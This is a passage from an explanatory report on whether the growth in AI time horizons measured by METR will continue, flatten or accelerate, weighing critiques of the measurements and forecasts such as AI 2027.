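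| S-curve | Almost never | None |

As Moss warns, the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. They also leave out the largest uncertainty, the choice between the rows. Someone who finds a ceiling likely for other reasons will find no reason in these data to change their mind.

The tie does not favour flattening, because the power law could bend in either direction and its best fit bends upwards. Moss concludes that, at least in that model, the data do not support growth slower than exponential. A METR researcher replied that a straight line or a slightly upward power law would probably fit best if the analysis went back to 2019. Moss then added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none of the smooth curves fitted well around a kink in the data near Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

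### What METR measured next

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because data from the early part of one can't determine its ceiling. That doesn't quite answer Ge and colleagues, who think the data now extend past the curve's midpoint. New measurements can test their view, because a curve with a ceiling of about 200 minutes (3.3 hours) rules out much longer horizons. The figures below come from METR, Lee and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

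| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, with an estimated horizon more than three times the implied ceiling. Part of the difference comes from METR's switch to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.2 hours, which is near the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly below the interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The simple logistic curve had therefore failed by May 2026, even allowing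 for METR's large margins of error.

These results are weaker evidence against the product model. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. The AI models of early 2026 scored well above both curves, which is evidence against the fitted numbers but little evidence about a later plateau. METR's chart cannot test the plateau because it ends with Claude Mythos in May. According to Metavert, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

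### Calling the end too early

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, uses Ge and colleagues' fit as its main example of a common mistake. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve.) Alexander accepts that every exponential trend levels off eventually, but he objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone happens to be studying it.

His other examples are series of official forecasts. For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but the rates kept falling at much the same pace. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but it did not. Sandberg and colleagues describe a similar history for oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between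 1985 and 2000. Since then, forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak, while production has kept rising.

These examples show that people who rightly believe a trend must eventually end can still make bad forecasts for decades. But Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often predictions of flattening fail. He also describes a trend that did end. The air speed record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h. No one had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands.

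That is very close to Ge and colleagues' account of AI. They disagree with Alexander mainly about how likely the next technology is to arrive. Alexander's follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the landmark discoveries that led to current language models. The last four date from 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, which suggests that the next might come soon, but the list also has a 43-year gap before 2010.

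### The rule of equal remaining life

When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid growth had lasted about seven years when he wrote. He puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within two years. If we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if that fraction is more than 7/9, which has a probability of 1 − 7/9 = 2/9.

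The precision is misleading, because small changes in the assumptions produce very different answers. Alexander says a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this can mean two incompatible things. If the median remaining life equals the current age, the chance of surviving two more years is 7/9, as Alexander assumes. If the mean remaining life equals the current age, that chance is (7/9)², or 60%, and the chance of an end within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

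The starting date matters even more. Alexander says to count from when the trend last changed shape. On METR's chart, that arguably happened when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, 20 months before his essay. The rule then gives a 24/(20 + 24), or 55%, chance that the faster growth since that release ends within two years. This does not have to mean a slowdown, because the rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, and the 2024 change was an acceleration.

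The assumption that we are observing AI's growth at a random moment is also doubtful, because people began asking how long it would last only once it had become spectacular and expensive. That point may be nearer the end of the growth than the beginning.

Ord also stresses that the argument depends on knowing nothing except the trend's age. Gott's method has done well in such cases. He applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared, and the 42 that had closed by 2016 all closed within his 95% ranges. When we know more, the rule can be useless even if it is right on average. Applied to people, it gives a 10-year-old ten more years to live and a 90-year-old ninety more. Ord shows that these errors balance out over whole lifetimes, but a table of life expectancies would give far better predictions.

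Forecasters know more about AI than its age, including how much money and computing power its growth has required. Alexander agrees that a model of those causes is better than his rule. He offers the rule to people who reject such models, and argues that anyone who expects AI progress to flatten before it reaches some alarming level must either present a model or accept the default. The same demand applies to people who extend METR's line without a model.

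### What survives of the flattening view

METR's later measurements contradict the claim that AI had already passed its inflection point in 2025. The weaker claim, that growth will slow if no new method replaces reasoning, remains open, and the evidence since METR's chart ended is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic published in November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a plateau beginning in the summer of 2026.

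*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the newest case for slower growth, using data on work inside AI companies. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's trend predicted. This is evidence that the benchmark trend overstates progress in real work. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because the tasks still grew longer and the data cover only four months.

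A real slowdown would also take time to detect. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, the old trend would overestimate the horizon by a factor of 2.8 after a year. Even after METR added more long tasks, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, so a single measurement could not reliably reveal the change for most of that year. An apparent slowdown could also be misleading. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen warn that longer tasks may not get harder for AI at the same rate as the existing ones. If they got harder more quickly, the horizon would seem to level off even while ability improved steadily.

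An unseen ceiling matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. Suppose that the exponential path is now at a tenth of the ceiling and doubles every seven months. Extending the line will then overestimate the horizon by about a third after one year, which is within METR's usual error. The forecast will be about twice the true value after two years and four and a half times the true value after three.

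## The argument that the measurements cannot support the forecast

Some critics accept that the points on METR's chart form a straight line but doubt that they measure anything reliably enough to support a forecast. METR's own researchers agree with much of this criticism. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He still defends the slope of the long-run trend, but not the exact horizon of any one model. A constant error in the horizons would not change that slope, but an error that has grown over the years would, making the forecast less accurate the further it extends.

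### Too few long tasks

For most of 2025 the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, but only 14 of METR's original 170 tasks were that long, so a handful of tasks could decide a model's position on the chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at just under an hour. The model had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

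*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, explains that short tasks can't make up for the shortage of long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take under four minutes. But it also succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, so its results on the easier tasks are almost no help in estimating its limit. Repeating the same task doesn't help much either. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. If the attempts were independent, that would happen about 60% of the time.

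In January 2026 METR responded by increasing the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.2 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval is still wide. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure behind the original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The same critics suspected that METR underestimated AI because it ran models in its own software rather than in commercial products such as Claude Code. METR had already tested this and found no significant difference, and the critics corrected their post.

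### Training towards the test

Most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection called HCAST, and METR has published a short description of each task in it. A developer could use those descriptions to create or buy similar tasks for training. It might also train on similar tasks without thinking of METR, because many of the tasks in the one-to-four-hour range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and AI companies want to improve at both anyway.

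About 85% of the tasks have private instructions and solutions. In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR recalculated every horizon without the public tasks to check whether they had distorted the results. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from a small set of machine-learning research problems with public solutions. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects the model is simply good at problems like these, where the aim is to make a program faster or more accurate.

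Barry's comparison can detect leaked answers but not training on similar problems, because a private task may closely resemble thousands of training tasks. Kwa concedes this. Developers can train a model on any kind of task that a program can mark automatically, and they do so on a large scale. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use in training, which Kwa says is hard.

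This kind of error could affect the slope. If training has come to resemble METR's tasks more closely since 2024, some of the recent growth in horizons comes from that resemblance and would not carry over to other work.

### Tidy tasks, mostly from software

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He takes much of his evidence from METR's own paper. The tasks are marked automatically, which excludes work that needs a judgement of quality. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are set up so that a single mistake has serious consequences.

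METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa adds that METR mostly creates tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two. This could favour the kinds of work AI is about to get better at.

Horizons can be far shorter outside software. Kwa reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

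In some fields the measure may not work at all, because a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found little relationship between the two in tasks about understanding videos. In a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

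The best check on METR's chart is real work inside AI companies. Naam compared 80% horizons on such work with horizons extrapolated from the chart, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or almost three years at seven months per doubling. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam had to infer METR-style horizons for recent models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

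The evidence on the slope is more favourable to METR. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded in March 2026 on 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and by October on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The length of task at which they succeeded 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam found that the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October. Both findings could be right if the length of task AI can do reliably is growing more slowly than the length it can do occasionally.

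### Why half marks count as a pass

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, objects most strongly to METR's 50% success standard. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is his response to the alarm over METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. He calls 50% a low bar and regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI. Some forecasters worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus answers that plenty of room would remain if METR required 80% success, and more if it required 95%.

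METR chose a 50% success rate partly because it is the easiest level to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Almost all of them would have to be free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Kwa notes that METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

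METR's fitted curve gives a poor estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at Marcus's 95% success rate. The fit gives the model a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and extending the curve puts the 95% horizon at about five minutes. But the model succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, so its real 95% horizon on METR's tasks was probably closer to half an hour.

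Twelve hours is 24 times as long as half an hour, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If that ratio stays constant, someone who requires 95% reliability should expect each milestone 32 months later than the headline chart suggests at a seven-month doubling time, or 18 months later at a four-month doubling time. If reliability improves more slowly than the 50% horizon, as Naam's figures suggest, the delay will keep growing.

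How reliable a model needs to be depends on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer who can test a program in minutes may gain a lot from a model that fails half the time. Kwa agrees with Marcus that other tasks aren't worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to notice.

### Uncertain human times

The vertical axis of METR's chart depends on knowing how long each task takes a person. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human timing and used an expert's estimate. Most of the longer tasks were estimated this way.

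Barry checked the reliability of such figures using tasks that had several timings, or both a timing and an earlier estimate. About 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of his best estimate of the task's true length, and 80% of the earlier estimates were within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than their labels, since some are included only because an error made them look long. This would inflate the horizons of the best models. Barry's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

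Other choices make the horizons too short. METR ignores human attempts that fail, although a failure after several hours suggests that the task takes even longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026), a reanalysis, found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

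Witkin also criticises METR for timing a very small and biased sample of its own peers. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changes much less, by under 10% in every version of that analysis, because METR's tasks cover such a wide range of lengths. Kwa estimates the range at about 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR thinks, one of those doublings would be false, and the true doubling time would be only 8% longer.

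The same error would matter far more over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, METR's original estimates rose from 56 to 289 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. If the error produced one of those doublings, growth was only slightly more than half as fast as it appeared. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that this could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run trend is therefore better evidence for a forecast than the apparent acceleration.

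The way METR may have assigned tasks could bias even the long-run slope. If more skilled people got the harder tasks, their recorded times would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from a version of METR's formula:

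log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the system's chance of success and α is its ability, while t and β have the same meaning as in METR's formula. They then replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The curve f, which all 26 systems share, converts human time into difficulty for AI. The data determine its shape, except that it can never fall. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It rises in a nearly straight line for tasks under 2 minutes and for tasks over 30 minutes, but it is nearly flat in between. So a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

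A system's 50% horizon is the task length t at which difficulty, f(log₂ t), equals ability, α/β. An improvement in ability that lengthens the horizon only a little where f is steep can move it across a whole range of task lengths where f is nearly flat. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time above 30 minutes, but by only a fifth of a unit per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes would then take an improvement of 0.7 units, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take 3.3. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on METR's chart.

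Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the new curve was just fitting noise. They divided the tasks into 79 families of related problems, fitted their models to about four-fifths of the families and predicted the results on the rest. Their two models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six systems of the GPT-4 era, with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons are outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch is not a reason to distrust the 2026 estimates.

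Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Neither their calculation nor METR's uses release dates, so the method can't have created the trend, which they describe as entirely empirical. They also rescaled the ability scores α and plotted them on METR's chart. The scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's points may therefore be a good record of AI's ability on this set of tasks, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. A forecaster can still extend the line, but has less reason to conclude from it that AI will handle most tasks of a particular length.

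### Whether capability has a scale at all

Lewis's objection that no measure of general capability has consistent units applies to every chart of AI progress, not just METR's. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test has probably done better than someone who scores 4, but is not 50% better at mathematics. Without consistent units, the shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale.

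Lewis found that the percentage of METR's tasks a model completes closely predicts its time horizon. Each extra six percentage points, or roughly 14 of the 228 tasks, corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. The percentage of tasks completed rises in a fairly straight line that gets steeper in 2024, but the same results curve sharply upwards when plotted in hours.

Lewis suggests that the exponential may reflect how people work more than how AI improves. The time someone needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with a textbook, but he doubts that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. Psychologists who study how long people take on tests use models with this pattern. If it holds for METR's tasks, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential growth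 in the time horizon.

Treating hours as units of capability also has the odd consequence that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later, would count as a greater advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. METR's revised horizons for the two models are 293 and 719 minutes, so the increase of 426 minutes is larger than the earlier model's entire horizon.

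Lewis also suggests a reason for the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's task set combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones. If small differences in ability matter more on the longer tasks, steady progress will look faster once models reach them, which happened at about that time. Something similar may have affected the Epoch Capabilities Index, because researchers introduced many new reasoning benchmarks in the same period. If so, the two measures could agree because they share a distortion. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

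This argument undermines the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every seven months, as well as any argument from the shape of a curve alone that capability is flattening. It does not undermine forecasts of the time horizon itself.

### When the tasks run out

By early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, none of which takes a person more than about 30 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, more than twice as long as any task in the set. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

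Barry found that the estimate was almost as sensitive to the method of analysis. In one check, he counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made METR's fitted curve decline very gradually, and there were no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where the model stopped succeeding. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

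| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Figure quoted by Becker | About 14.5 hours |
| After METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting | 12.0 hours |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 hours |

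All these figures are within METR's interval, but every change lowers the estimate. Even so, the lowest figure is only 1.2 doublings below 12 hours. Accepting it would delay a forecast by about eight months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by less than five months if it doubles every four.

In May 2026, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The estimate is good evidence that Mythos could do long software tasks, but it can't show whether the model was on the old trend or far above it.

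Writing longer tasks is an obvious remedy, but it is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could spare a month. In replies to the April critique, METR staff said that money was not the only obstacle, because most tasks that take more than 16 hours are not self-contained and involve other people or changing goals. METR and Epoch AI also built MirrorCode, a set of very long programming tasks, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, a job that Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks.

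METR has also tried measuring progress in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human experts achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per attempt, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. This measure takes longer to become too easy for AI models than a pass-or-fail test does, but the results come from one contest and the human cost is very uncertain.

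METR extended its main chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some AI capabilities are still growing exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so the doubts about how long tasks take people apply more strongly to them.

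The update also includes tests of judgement, which the earlier tasks mostly left out. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Predicting whether AI can take over research means predicting these skills, because much of research is deciding what is worth trying. METR's chart can't yet be used for that prediction, because there is no trend to extend when no model produces a useful design.

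## The argument that progress is faster than exponential

Some forecasters think it is too cautious to assume a constant doubling time. METR's seven-month figure is an average over a period beginning in 2019, and horizons grew much faster in the later part of that period. Some also expect doubling times to keep shrinking, because AI systems now help build their successors.

### A steeper line in recent years

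When METR revised its chart in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the recent part of the trend became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

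The revised interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days that fell within the original interval of 129 to 211 days. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024, which is based on fewer than a dozen models.

Part of the steepening comes from the change in tasks. When the same models were tested on the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to that mix.

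*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post written soon after the revision, takes 3.5 months as the recent doubling time, or about tenfold growth a year. METR's tasks are mostly coding, so the post also checks the Epoch Capabilities Index, where progress became about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in an index built only from mathematics tests and attributes the change to reasoning models. But OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model until September 2024, so either the speed-up began later than the post suggests or reasoning explains only part of it. Lewis's suspicion that the two main measures share a distortion also applies to this evidence.

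A break like this does not show that growth is faster than exponential. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four and stayed there, the logarithmic chart would have two straight segments, and a forecaster should extend the second one.

### A lasting change or a one-time gain

The second segment may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, because it attributes much of the recent growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers started with very little of it, so they could increase it quickly at modest cost. If reinforcement learning takes up 5% of a company's training compute, and total training compute grows fourfold a year, the company can increase reinforcement learning tenfold a year for about three years, until it takes up 78% of the total (5% × 2.5³). After that, reinforcement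 learning can grow hardly any faster than total training compute.

Even a temporary speed-up would leave a permanent gain. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would double 6.9 times, compared with 3.4 times at the old seven-month pace. They would then be about ten times as long as the old trend predicted, a level that trend would have reached two years later. A forecaster who expects the old pace to return should therefore extend the seven-month trend from the new, higher level.

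Some early evidence supported this reading. A reader of the post pointed out that METR's 80% horizons barely grew for a while after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3, and then returned to roughly their earlier slope. The 50% horizons showed no such clear slowdown, but some METR staff thought noise had inflated the latest of them.

Alternatively, the faster pace may last. The post notes that training compute and time horizons had both grown about three- to fourfold a year before the break. Time horizons then began growing faster, but spending on compute did not, which suggests that researchers can find new methods that raise capability without costing much more. If they keep finding such methods, progress need not return to the seven-month trend when the rapid growth from one method ends.

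### Doubling times that keep shrinking

Growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps falling. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. The time needed for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If the doubling time stayed at four months, only ten would fit.

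The 40-month figure does not depend on the starting time horizon. An AI that can handle one-minute tasks would reach tasks of unlimited length on the same day as one that can already handle week-long tasks. But the figure depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, as shown by the table, which gives the growth in the time horizon if the first doubling takes four months.

| Time from now | No shrinkage | 5% per doubling | 10% per doubling | 15% per doubling |
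|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 9-fold | 10-fold | 13-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 124-fold | 415-fold | 18,000-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 3,200-fold | 3.8 million-fold | Unlimited since month 27 |

For forecasts of a few months, it makes little difference whether the doubling time is constant or slowly shrinking. Over a year, it is the difference between 8-fold and 13-fold growth, which new measurements could hardly distinguish because METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two. By the third year, a constant doubling time gives a forecast of 512-fold growth, while a slowly shrinking one gives growth without limit.

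### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

A blogger known as titotal criticized a well-known forecast that depended on this kind of curve. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend and gave a 45% weight to the possibility that doubling times would shrink.

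titotal thought that this weight was too high and that many other curves fitted the data. The model also did badly when titotal ran it backwards to see whether it reproduced past time horizons.

The group blamed the last problem largely on a bug. After the group fixed it, the version with shrinking doubling times matched the past much better, but the exponential version matched it worse. The group admitted that it had not run this check before publishing and that the good match was partly luck. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved one author's median date from August 2027 to November 2029, mostly because of repairs to the model rather than new evidence about AI. The group defends using an imperfect model by arguing that the alternative is intuition alone.

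The group still expects faster-than-exponential growth, and now thinks that 45% was too low. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The group also argues that very long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a thousand-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new knowledge in every field.

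These arguments are little help in predicting dates. Horizons could grow exponentially until the last few doublings and only then grow much faster. The group's claim is also about growth relative to "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it. If effective compute grows more slowly in future, horizons could accelerate relative to it without accelerating from year to year.

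### When AI fails no faster than people do

Measuring an AI's horizon against human failure rates suggests how it could become unlimited at a definite date. METR's 50% horizon can be infinite only if the AI's success rate stops falling as tasks get longer. But people also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could outperform them at every length, and have an unlimited horizon by the human comparison, while still failing most long tasks.

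METR's formula, log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, can describe both people and AI systems, each with their own α and β. The two curves cross at

log₂ t = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

Recent models have a higher α than METR's human participants, so they are more reliable on short tasks. They have usually had a higher β as well, so their success rate falls faster as tasks get longer and they lose their lead. GPT-5 was more reliable than the participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours. As β_AI falls towards β_human, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. Once the two are equal, the AI is ahead at every task length, so gradual improvement in β could produce an infinite human-relative horizon by a finite date.

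In METR's data, this had almost happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve crosses the human one at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The figure mainly shows how unstable the measure is. METR considers its human results weak because the participants had too little incentive to succeed. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point would fall to 36 minutes.

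The human curve is also a strange standard for long projects. Extended to one-month tasks, it gives people a 3% chance of success, and an AI that matched it would fail too often for any employer to give it a month's work.

### Why the AI Futures Project looked beyond time horizons

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They did not know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People who disagree about how fast time horizons accelerate can also get vastly different dates from the same measurements.

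They therefore added two other quantities, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so their simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

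Nobody knows the current uplift very well. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR considered this too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, which may well be too high. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the predicted date of the automated coder back by almost a year, while starting from 4 brings it forward by eight months. With shrinking doubling times, though, a small change in one assumption can move the date by several years. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as mildly encouraging.

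### AI that speeds up AI research

The usual explanation for shrinking doubling times is a feedback loop. AI does part of the work of developing better AI, the better AI does more of that work, and the next improvement arrives sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI can develop its own successors with little or no human help. In the example with 10% shrinkage, progress would be about 11% faster after each doubling of the time horizon (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

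A large gain in productivity can produce a much smaller gain in progress. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code researchers write by eight, and coding used to take up half their time. Under a standard economic formula, their total output rises to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level. Overall progress speeds up even less, because it also depends on the compute available for training and experiments.

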